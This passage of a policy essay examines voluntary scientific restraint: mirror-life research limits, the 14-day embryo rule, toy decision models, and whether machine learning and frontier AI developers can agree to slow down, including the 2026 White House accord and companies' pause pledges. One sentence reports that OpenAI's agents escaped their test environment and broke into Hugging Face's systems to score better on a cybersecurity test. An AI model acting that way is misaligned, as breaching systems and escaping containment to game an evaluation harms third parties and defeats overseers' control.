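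The sharpest disagreement is over the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes are the molecular machines that build a cell's proteins. A mirror version would make mirror proteins much easier to produce, which could speed up drug discovery but would also supply an essential part of a mirror cell. One laboratory has already made pieces of one, according to Evans et al. (2025). Some scientists think nobody should make a complete one. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would rather nobody did, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. Oehm thinks researchers should stop some way before the last step, because if the limit is set right next to disaster, even a small breach puts the world at risk.

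Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou, has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) agreed that prohibiting dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial, but called it premature to halt research on mirror molecules. He stressed how hard the work is. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest reported, and was still years away from even a simplified ribosome, which would make only short proteins. A mirror bacterium would need hundreds or thousands of different components, folded correctly and assembled in the right order, and nobody can yet build even an ordinary living cell this way.

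Zhu proposes updating the rules as knowledge grows, with a checkpoint when someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from natural parts. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so he believes governments would still have time to act. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, similarly says in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* that "we should not restrict research too early".

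Zhu has more to lose from restrictions than most scientists, but he knows the practical obstacles better than almost anyone. His checkpoint would be easy to recognize, and waiting for it would avoid disrupting work on the dozens of mirror molecules now being developed as drugs. However, governments would have to negotiate just after scientists had worked out most of the method. By then, more laboratories might be able to make the ingredients, and more companies might depend on them. Oehm worries that if the discussion starts too late, researchers will already have done the work.

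Narrower proposals avoid this dispute. Fady would begin with a moratorium on research intended to create mirror cells. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that Gérard Escher, a senior adviser at the Geneva foundation, argued for clear, narrow red lines over sweeping global rules. Such limits would be easy to accept, but someone working toward other goals could still collect nearly all the ingredients of a mirror cell. The American policy leaves the same gap. It covers research with a "substantial risk" of a prohibited outcome, so whether it applies to a mirror ribosome would depend on how reviewers judged that risk.

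Regulators may also struggle to define a mirror organism. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, describes this difficulty with ordinary synthetic cells, which range from lifeless chemical mixtures to structures with their own genomes. Rules designed for particular organisms or DNA sequences fit these cells poorly.

### The 14-day rule

Embryologists have worked under a limit of this kind for much longer. In 1979, a year after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation, an American government ethics board proposed that no one should keep a human embryo growing in a laboratory for more than 14 days. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. The primitive streak, the first sign of the body's axis, appears at about 14 days, and after that an embryo can no longer split into twins.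 Laboratories at the time could keep embryos alive for little more than a week, so the rule prevented no research that was then possible, and it helped win public permission for that research.

In 2016 teams at the Rockefeller University in New York and the University of Cambridge reported growing human embryos for 12 to 13 days. Both teams stopped to stay within the 14-day limit, so it held the first time it constrained research. That same month, three bioethics specialists called in *Nature* for a review of the rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed work past 14 days from its guidelines' list of prohibited research. It called for public discussion and said that specialist committees could consider individual proposals where they had broad public support and the law allowed them.

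National laws have been slower to change. Britain, Australia and Canada have a 14-day limit in law, while China and Japan have one in official guidelines. Germany prohibits research on human embryos. The United States has no federal time limit, although Congress bars federal funding for research that destroys embryos. In 2023 official advisers in the Netherlands recommended extending the limit to 28 days, and Britain's fertility regulator did the same in 2024, but in both countries only parliament can change the limit.

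The rule shows that people can agree on a limit decades before anyone can cross it, and that the limit can still hold once crossing it becomes possible. It also suggests that laws last longer than professional norms. The stem cell society dropped its absolute ban five years after researchers came close to the limit, while those who wanted to change British law still had to persuade Parliament. If mirror life follows the same course, scientists' current statements will probably start to weaken once the work looks feasible.

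But the rule is outdated in one respect. Researchers can now grow structures that resemble early embryos from stem cells, without a fertilised egg, and many of the older laws do not clearly cover them. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that these developments had caught policymakers "completely off guard". A ban on mirror bacteria could similarly fail to cover a cell that was only partly mirrored. The consequences of breaking such a ban would also be very different from those of breaking the embryo rule. The embryo rule could have survived someone growing an embryo for 15 days in 1995, but a single escape of mirror bacteria might be impossible to undo.

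### Acting before the evidence

Zhu also objects that acting this early means acting in ignorance. He points out that it would have been premature to ban alternating current long before cities had electricity. The danger biologists feared from recombinant DNA in 1974 proved almost non-existent. Ignorance can also make people too relaxed. *Regenesis*, for example, wrongly described mirror life's isolation as a safety feature.

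This is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, and a simple model shows the trade-off. Let C be the chance that a restraint adopted in year t would hold, and let K be the chance that scientists could prove a real danger by then. Governments that act only on proof have a C × K chance of preventing the harm. Suppose C = e^(−0.05t) and K = 1 − e^(−0.1t). These rates are invented for illustration and are not estimates for mirror life.

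| Year of action | Chance that restraint holds (C) | Chance of proof (K) | Chance of prevention (C × K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 18% | 16% |
| 11 | 58% | 67% | 38% |
| 30 | 22% | 95% | 21% |

If control decays at rate a and knowledge grows at rate b, the best time to act is ln(1 + b/a)/b, which here is 10 × ln 3, or about 11 years. Waiting for proof is still a poor policy, because acting even at the best time would fail more often than not. If scientists learned twice as fast, the best time would be year 8 and the chance of prevention would rise to 53%. Halving the rate at which control decays would also raise the chance to 53%, but the best time would be year 16.

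In this model, studying the danger helps as much as slowing the field's growth does. Scientists can do much of this research without building anything dangerous. Reversing every molecule in an experiment should not change the result, so ordinary bacteria living on mirror nutrients can show how mirror bacteria would live on ordinary nutrients. *Microbial Primer* recommends experiments of this kind, and Fady's centre is offering grants for research on immunity and antibiotics. Work on a mirror ribosome is harder to judge, because it would both add to knowledge and bring mirror life closer.

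The smooth decline in C is too optimistic for irreversible harm, because control could end on the day someone succeeds. If that day is equally likely to fall at any time between years 10 and 30, the best moment in the example moves from year 11 to year 10, the last year in which nobody could yet have succeeded.

Dropping the demand for proof makes a larger difference. In the model, a ban adopted today would certainly hold, but it would be needless if the danger turned out not to be real. With a 10% chance that the danger is real, an immediate ban is better than waiting until year 11 for proof if the harm would be more than about 15 times as bad as a needless ban. With a 1% chance, the harm would have to be about 160 times as bad. A worldwide ecological catastrophe would easily exceed both thresholds.

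Zhu argues that if such distant possibilities of catastrophe justified moratoria on basic research, people would also have to regulate many other imagined dangers across biotechnology, chemistry, physics and computer science. This is a serious objection to any argument that looks only at the size of the harm. For mirror bacteria, the best answer is that a needless ban would sacrifice very little, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. A ban on mirror ribosomes would sacrifice more and remove only part of the danger, so the case for it is much less clear.

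In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge advised people to choose options whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, and to be wary of anything that needs heavy investment or takes a long time to change. He did not expect better forecasts to solve his dilemma. Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt argued in 2010 that the dilemma draws too sharp a line between early ignorance and later knowledge, because the aims behind research can be examined from the start. Their point applies well to mirror life, because the American grant of 2019 stated its goal openly and anybody could have asked then whether it was a good one.

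Collingridge's remedy also requires people to survive their mistakes so they can learn from them, so it seems to fail when they may not survive the first. But governments can apply it to the ban as well as to the technology, because they can lift a moratorium but probably could not recall a mirror bacterium that had spread. *Advances and risks in mirror life research*, which the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism published in October 2026, similarly favors prevention over countermeasures because a mirror organism could reproduce without natural limits. On this reading, his remedy supports early restraint, provided that the restraint is easy to reverse. New evidence might lead governments to lift a needless ban early enough that it did only a fifth as much damage as a permanent one. In that case, the harm in the example would have to be only about three times as bad as a permanent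 needless ban, instead of 15 times, to justify acting at once.

Restraints can become entrenched too. Researchers who lose funding move to other work, their skills disperse, and a legal limit can remain long after the reasons for it have weakened. Both the 2024 warning and the Asilomar statement leave room for new evidence, but neither sets a date for reviewing it. A fixed term, like the five years that Lander, Baylis and their colleagues suggested for heritable genome editing, would make a mistaken ban easier to correct. It would also give opponents of a justified ban regular chances to end it before anyone had proved the danger.

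## Has machine learning as a whole grown too large for voluntary restraint?

Machine learning, the branch of computing behind almost all current AI, trains programs on data instead of having people write out every rule. Tens of thousands of people contribute to its literature, which has been doubling nearly nine times as fast as that of the life sciences. If agreement gets harder as a field grows, it should be harder in machine learning than in almost any other field.

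### The growth curve

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. One of the largest, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), began in 2013, and its submission counts form a fairly consistent series. Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics, counts 67 submissions in 2013 and 490 in 2017. ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 19,525 for 2026. Between 2017 and 2026, submissions therefore grew at a continuous rate of ln(19,525/490)/9, or 0.41 a year, and doubled about every 20 months (0.693/0.41 years).

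| Year | ICLR submissions | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 67 | – |
| 2017 | 490 | 17 months |
| 2020 | 2,594 | 15 months |
| 2022 | 3,422 | 60 months |
| 2026 | 19,525 | 19 months |

ICLR 2027 received far more papers than the roughly 29,000 expected from this trend. In an October social media post, the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026) put the number at 60,000 and shared a claim that it exceeded all previous years combined. The claim is plausible, since Paper Copilot's totals for those years, which leave out 2015 and 2016, add up to about 56,000.

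Other conferences have grown quickly too. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) received 21,575 submissions in 2025 (NeurIPS, 2025). The Chinese technology site Leiphone reports that submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 12,107 in 2025 to 23,918 in 2026. Leiphone also reports a third-party count of 42,024 full papers submitted to the 2027 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

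Attendance has grown much more slowly than the number of papers. NeurIPS had 8,008 participants in 2017 and about 26,400 in 2025, a doubling time of 4.7 years. Travel costs and venue size limit attendance, but the gap suggests that paper output has grown faster than the number of people writing papers.

### What submissions miss

One person can appear on many papers, although ICLR found that fewer than 0.2% of authors had more than 20 submissions in 2026. The same paper can also be submitted to several conferences. ICLR (2026) rejected 8,408 papers that year and authors withdrew another 5,042, and many of these were presumably submitted elsewhere. The best headcount comes from AAAI. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI's 2026 conference drew nearly 29,000 papers from 75,000 different authors. That number still includes people who helped with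 only one paper.

AI now writes some of the submissions. *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) describes a detection exercise which found that 9% of ICLR's 2026 papers were more than half AI-written. The organisers rejected papers that cited nonexistent publications, and ICLR (2025) warned of authors who submitted several slightly different versions of one paper. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions for 2027 with unfinished or placeholder content, including several whose text says that the results must be replaced with real measurements.

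However, AI-written papers did not create the trend. Authors submitted their papers for ICLR 2023 in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT, and by then submissions had been doubling every 22 months since 2017. AI-written papers may account for some of the recent jump, so the figure of 60,000 papers does not show that the number of researchers tripled in a year.

Conference submissions also leave out work that companies keep private. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report omitted the model's size and training details. Conference counts therefore miss much of the work on the most capable systems, even as they exaggerate the number of active researchers. The exaggeration matters less than it might seem, because even if a count were five times too high, the field would reach that size in less than four years at this rate of growth.

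### When could a window have existed?

Neural networks were still a minority interest in autumn 2012, when three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network they had trained on two consumer graphics cards. Perhaps a dozen groups were then seriously trying to train such networks. Machine learning as a whole had also been small. The NeurIPS conference accepted between 127 and 158 papers a year from 1990 to 1994, by Paper Copilot's count, and 1,354 people attended in 2010.

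Nobody asked these researchers to stop. The British mathematician I. J. Good had predicted in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines, and he thought a very large artificial neural network would probably help produce the first one. But he wanted people to build one early because he believed human survival depended on doing so. In 2009 AAAI convened a panel at Asilomar on the long-term future of AI, deliberately echoing the biologists' 1975 meeting there. Most of the panel's members doubted that machines would rapidly improve themselves or that people would lose control of them on a large scale. A moratorium then might also have covered the wrong methods, since few experts expected neural networks to overtake the alternatives.

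The next candidate is the period from 2015 to 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, brought leading AI researchers together in Puerto Rico and then at Asilomar. The first meeting produced an open letter calling for research on how to make AI safe and beneficial. The second produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of attendees. One was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Perhaps ten or twenty groups could train the largest networks of the day, and several of their leaders attended.

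This looks like the best opportunity of the four, because the field's leaders took the danger seriously and were still few enough to meet in one room. But the organisers asked nobody to give anything up, and it is hard to say what they should have asked for. In 1974, Paul Berg's committee could name the experiments it feared. In January 2017, the most impressive AI systems played board games and recognised pictures, and Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, until that June.

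In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, a language model (a program trained to predict text). The company feared that people would use the finished model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it released only a small version. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

Many others could do the same work. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that month two recent Brown University graduates released their own version, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. At that price, dozens of groups and possibly hundreds could have done the same. One student in Munich built a copy and announced that he would release it, but changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI. Restraint would have required persuading everyone else who could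 build a copy, too. The nine-month delay did give researchers time to study misuse. Because the danger proved modest, though, the episode is weak evidence about how people would behave if they thought a release could be catastrophic.

By March 2023 the danger was much more credible. Grace wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%. That month the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. No leading developer announced a pause, and in May Google said it was training its next large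 model, Gemini.

| Date | NeurIPS attendance | Groups able to do the relevant work (rough estimates) | What people asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2012 | 1,676 in 2012 | About a dozen | Nothing | No restraint |
| 2015–2017 | 3,852 rising to 8,008 | Ten to twenty | Safety research and cooperation | Broad support, but no work stopped |
| 2019 | 13,000 | Dozens, possibly hundreds | Delay in releasing one model | Full release after nine months, with a copy already public |
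| 2023 | 16,382 | A handful | A six-month pause in the largest training runs | No developer announced a pause |

The number of people in the field rose throughout, but the number of groups able to do the work in question fell sharply between 2019 and 2023 because the work had become so much more expensive. Far fewer groups were capable of it when the 2023 letter failed than at the time of the biologists' pause in 1974, so the size of the field explains that failure poorly. Competition seems a better explanation. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the date on the letter, and a pause at that level would have meant that its rivals stopped while they were behind.

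### The case that the window has closed

Voluntary restraint would almost certainly fail if everyone in the field had to hold back. With 75,000 people deciding independently, an agreement has at least an even chance of surviving only if each person's chance of breaking it is no more than about one in 108,000. Even if only 1% of them could do the restricted work, that limit would be about one in 1,100.

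An experiment at ICML 2026 gives some idea of how reliably people follow rules when little is at stake. The organisers assigned reviewers, some of them at random, to a policy that either banned language models or allowed limited help from them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted to at least one use it did not allow. Fewer than one in ten of the conference's reviewers answered the survey, so the true rates could be higher or lower. Researchers would surely take more care over a catastrophe than over a reviewing rule, but these reviewers had clear instructions and a professional duty to follow them.

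Publication is also harder to stop than it was in 1940, when Gregory Breit's committee could intercept papers at a few journals. ICLR makes every paper public, even those it rejects, and researchers routinely post their work online before any conference reviews it. Anyone interested may therefore have read the method before an editor could object.

The field spans many countries. ICLR's participants came from 38 countries in 2018 and 80 in 2026. Americans made up 24% of the 2026 total and people from China 18%, so an agreement between those two countries would have left out more than half of the participants. International ties are also easily strained. In 2026, NeurIPS's handbook linked to US sanctions restrictions much broader than those it had to follow, which alarmed researchers, and the conference had to apologise.

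These people also don't belong to one profession. A fertility doctor needs a licence and can lose it, but anyone may train a neural network. About a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee, and the organisers expected that share to be much higher the following year. If research clusters still have about 100 authors each, as Derek de Solla Price found in the 1960s, AAAI's 75,000 authors would form around 750 clusters. Most authors would have no personal reason to care what people in other clusters thought.

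Commercial stakes add to the difficulty. The experiments that Berg's colleagues postponed had mostly prospective commercial value, but AI companies already sell the product of the research they would have to give up. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, thought regulation to slow research would fail because politicians, voters and businesses like the jobs and cures that science brings. He also feared that the attempt would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies.

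### Slowing AI as an untried option

Grace's main complaint was that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without much thought. Many had spent years on the enormously ambitious project of designing a perfectly safe superintelligence, but considered it unrealistic to persuade people not to build a dangerous one. She thought they should hold both plans to the same standard. She counted a range of measures as slowing AI, including cutting funds, moving researchers to safer topics, and halting a category of work until someone could show it was safe.

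She argued that societies often restrain valuable technologies. Her examples include nuclear power, human cloning and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. These cases counter the claim that economic forces make every useful technology inevitable, but because most of them involve regulators or laws, they are much weaker evidence that a large field will restrain itself.

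Grace also pointed out that people can all refrain from something without making an agreement. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody would gain from it, and hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, because it would look odd. If most researchers came to believe that certain work would probably kill them, good information might restrain them as well as a treaty would. Disapproval of the work could also spread among people who had never examined the arguments. Neither mechanism requires researchers to know one another, so both could work in a field of 75,000. But neither would stop the researchers who disagreed, and a few of them may be enough to do the harm.

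Replying to the objection that AI is an arms race, Grace described a game with two players. A player who builds AI spends one unit. If either player builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and each player loses ten units. Otherwise, a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If neither builds, both get zero. Building alone returns −1 on average, so it is better to hold back if the other player does. If the other player builds, a player loses ten units by holding back and an average of six by building, so it is better to build. With these payoffs, mutual restraint is stable as long as the chance of disaster is above 45%. At the 5–10% that surveyed researchers gave, both players would always build. But Grace admits that she invented the numbers, and the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research.

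Growth could matter because each new player adds to the chance that somebody builds. With a 50% chance of disaster, a player should build if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that somebody else will. Suppose it gives each rival an independent 2% chance of building, and that several rival builders would be no worse for it than one. With eleven rivals, the chance that at least one builds is just under one in five, so the player should hold back. A twelfth rival raises the chance above one in five, so the player should build. Restraint can therefore collapse as a field grows, even when every member would prefer that nobody built.

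Grace quotes a different objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on AI risk. He argued that suitable chips are everywhere and published methods keep improving, so if the leading groups all held back, weaker ones would reach the same point within a few years. Grace answered that even a couple of years would be valuable, since safety research would continue and politics and public opinion might change. Both could be right, since Yudkowsky's objection is a serious one against renunciation, but a temporary pause can still be useful.

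Later events have partly answered the complaint that nobody had tried. Grace had guessed, on little evidence by her own account, that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would bring a decent slowdown. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies went on training larger models. They may not have been convinced in Grace's sense, which included making the problem a priority. But if leaders can publicly accept the danger and still feel unable to stop alone, informing them is not enough. One open letter, published within days of a major release, was also a very limited test of her idea.

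### Most researchers cannot do the most dangerous work

The 75,000 authors include people who study medical images, traffic forecasts and the mathematics of small networks. Almost none of them could do frontier training, which means training models at or near the largest scale and highest ability of the day, because only a few companies can afford it. If the danger lies in frontier training, nearly everyone in the field could comply with an agreement to limit it without changing their work.

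This is the strongest reply to the growth argument, but it depends on dangerous systems staying expensive to build. Ideas can come from anywhere in the field. Eight people wrote the transformer paper, and an equally small team on a modest budget could find a method that makes training ten times cheaper. Once published, the method would help everyone who trains large models. People can also modify released models for a small fraction of what it cost to train them. An agreement among large companies would not restrict any of this, so for cheap discoveries the size of the whole field is still the relevant measure.

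### Perhaps there never was a window

Machine learning may never have had a time when the capable groups were both few enough to agree on restraint and convinced of the danger. Before 2012, a few groups could easily have talked to one another, but a panel of experts saw little reason to worry. By the time many researchers were worried, the field had thousands of members and several very rich companies.

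Even on generous assumptions, there was little time to reach an agreement that would hold. If there were ten capable groups in 2012 and their number grew as fast as ICLR submissions later did, there would have been 34 by 2015, about the time of the Puerto Rico meeting. If each of those 34 groups had a 2% chance of breaking an agreement, it would have had only an even chance of holding.

The biologists of 1974 acted on a danger that nobody had demonstrated, so a lack of proof is not a complete explanation. But they knew which experiments worried them and roughly how those might cause harm, while AI researchers in 2015 had arguments about a future machine of unknown design. Mirror life is also a future danger, but its opponents can describe the organism they fear in detail. AI researchers lacked a description specific enough to identify which work to stop. The 2023 letter supplied one, systems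 more powerful than GPT-4, but by then the companies concerned were already racing each other.

Still, "never" is too strong. The participants at Asilomar in 2017 could have agreed on a condition for stopping later, such as a level of ability that would trigger a joint review. They might well have broken such an agreement when it became hard to keep, but that is a guess, because they never made one.

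### What the size of the field rules out

Machine learning is too large for any voluntary restraint that a single ordinary researcher could defeat. The field could not keep a cheap and useful method secret once several groups were close to finding it, and it could not get everyone to give up a kind of experiment that a student can run on rented computers. Shortening a pause would help only a little. Even if each of 75,000 people had a one-in-10,000 chance of defecting during a six-month pause, the chance that nobody did would be about one in 1,800.

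Restraint is still possible when it requires most researchers to take part rather than all of them. If half of the researchers working on a risky method moved to other topics, progress would probably slow even if the rest carried on. Funders could encourage this, and so could the kind of disapproval Grace describes. But voluntary appeals in a competitive field meet resistance. In autumn 2026 an appeal in China asked university teachers not to judge applicants for graduate study by their number of papers, and China Science Daily reports that opinion turned sharply against it within a month. That dispute involved the same fear of falling behind while others carry on, though it had nothing to do with danger.

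Conferences and preprint servers can impose limits without the consent of tens of thousands of researchers, and those limits can bind people who would ignore an appeal for restraint. For its 2027 conference, ICLR limited each author to 20 papers and each team without an experienced reviewer to one. It said it would reject excess papers at random until everyone was within the limits. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that the largest preprint server has also capped individual submissions.

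These rules control how much people submit, and a rule against dangerous content would be harder to apply. Conferences already have some of the staff for it. NeurIPS used 641 ethics reviewers in 2025, alongside nearly 22,000 technical reviewers. But reviewers see a paper only after the research is done, and rejected authors can post it on their own website. Controlling publication would therefore work best for methods that are hard to reproduce without the details, and would do very little about a model that a company does not plan to describe.

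The size of the field is also not directly relevant to an agreement about work that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Nearly all of those 75,000 authors would have nothing to give up and would not need to sign it.

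## Are the developers of frontier models few enough to agree?

Five developers, all owned by American companies, probably have more computing power than any other AI developers in the world. If an agreement to limit frontier training needed only their consent, and each had a 2% chance of breaking it, it would hold about 90% of the time. Failure would become more likely than success only if each developer's chance of breaking it reached about 13%. Five developers are comfortably few enough by the same arithmetic that rules out voluntary restraint among 75,000 researchers.

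### Counting the developers

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power each of the five was using in December 2025. The estimates are in units of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and newer chips count as more than one H100.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
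| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The shares are based on the main scenario in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), in which 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide and the five had 38% of the total. If new chips take six months to install instead of three, the world total falls to 12 million and their share rises to 51%. In both cases, roughly half or more of the world's AI chips were used for other things, such as selecting what people see on social media or running smaller companies' models.

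The leading developers' share of computing power is growing. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two developers started with 20% of the total and kept growing a third faster than the rest, they would have about 80% within five years.

Five is the lowest defensible count. Microsoft and Amazon have their own AI projects, though Epoch AI could not establish their size, and several Chinese companies release open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) that are not far behind in quality. A dozen seems a reasonable guess for the number of groups working near the frontier. If each of the twelve had the same 2% risk of breaking an agreement, it would still hold 78% of the time.

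The number of developers who must agree also depends on where the agreement sets its limit on training runs. A developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, so about 30,000 should be enough for one. Around ten million H100-equivalents were running outside the five companies at the end of 2025. Only a handful of groups could have broken a limit at GPT-4's level in March 2023, but the same limit would now need the consent of many more. An agreement with a fixed limit therefore soon loses the advantage of needing only a few parties.

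Developers also depend on a few suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design nearly all the chips. These suppliers could in principle restrain developers, but some of them also compete with their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also develops competing models. xAI, another competitor, agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic an entire data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. A supplier that cut off a customer for training too fast would lose a lot of money, and if it also trained models itself, few people would believe it had acted for safety.

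### A small group inside an old field

Few groups can train frontier models, as in a young field, but their people, methods and customers come from an old one. Of the four properties conflated in the phrase "young and small", only the number of capable groups clearly favours restraint.

Far more money is at stake than in any of the biological cases. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing that year. When Paul Berg and his colleagues put off their experiments in 1974, the first well-known genetic engineering company did not yet exist.

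A joint pause might cost less than these sums suggest. Companies could keep selling their existing models and use the idle research chips to serve more customers. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025. If it did the same in 2026, a pause would free chips costing up to $25 billion a year, and the price of renting chips had risen by about 30%. A company that stops mainly risks losing its place in the race, which would happen only if the others carried on. A company that is behind would have more reason to object, because a pause would keep it behind.

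Cohesion is harder to judge. Staff move between the companies and share many of the same worries. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). This is much more agreement than the physicists of 1939 reached. But the statement asked for the means to slow down later and did not require its signatories to stop any work.

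### What the companies have agreed

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The signatories include the five largest developers and the main chip designer, but not Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese company.

The two-page accord has four layers, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor should check it again, and a committee of independent directors should oversee all of it. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and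 Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

In December the companies accepted deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold its board committee's first meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

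These are safety procedures, and a company could follow all of them while still training larger models as fast as it could buy chips. The same is true of the plans that three chief executives published in June and July, which *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes. Amodei wanted compulsory outside testing of powerful models, with legal authority to block their release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body that would receive models up to 30 days before release, and Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum, led by Washington, to set standards. All three plans would act mainly on finished models. Such rules may slow training indirectly, because a company has less reason to build a model it might not be allowed to sell. But the company could still use an unreleased model internally, including to design the next one.

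### Offers to stop if others do

For years, developers have made conditional promises to stop, and the conditions have become easier to escape. In one of the oldest, OpenAI pledged in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). OpenAI would decide for itself whether a project qualified.

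In September 2023 Anthropic made a firmer promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to make them safe. A revision in October 2024 added that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause even if its rivals did not, but retained a promise to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

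The change is what we would expect in a race, where a company that stops alone loses its position and may do little to reduce the danger. It also shows that a voluntary rule is weak when the company that made it can rewrite it. None of the companies had to break its policy, because each could amend it before the condition for stopping was met.

Executives have become more willing to say that everyone should slow down together. In January 2026, Hassabis said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own training. A company can therefore stop by itself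 to fix an urgent problem of its own, but that is a much smaller step than holding back for months while its rivals continue.

The strongest statements came on 12 September. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

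The agreement had one immediate result. Amodei said Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-level access, with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei also wanted the leading laboratories to accept limits on the rate of progress, but the accord they signed seventeen days later did not mention speed.

Each company may be willing to keep a joint limit honestly and lack only confidence in the others, in which case a trustworthy way of checking would be nearly enough. A less hopeful possibility is that each would like the others to slow down and would cheat if they did. The companies' statements fit both equally well, because a company that offers to stop if everyone stops doesn't have to do anything until everyone does.

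### A model of five, four, three or two

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, supports the less hopeful reading. It models how fast teams would work, rather than how carefully, which was the subject of the older race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

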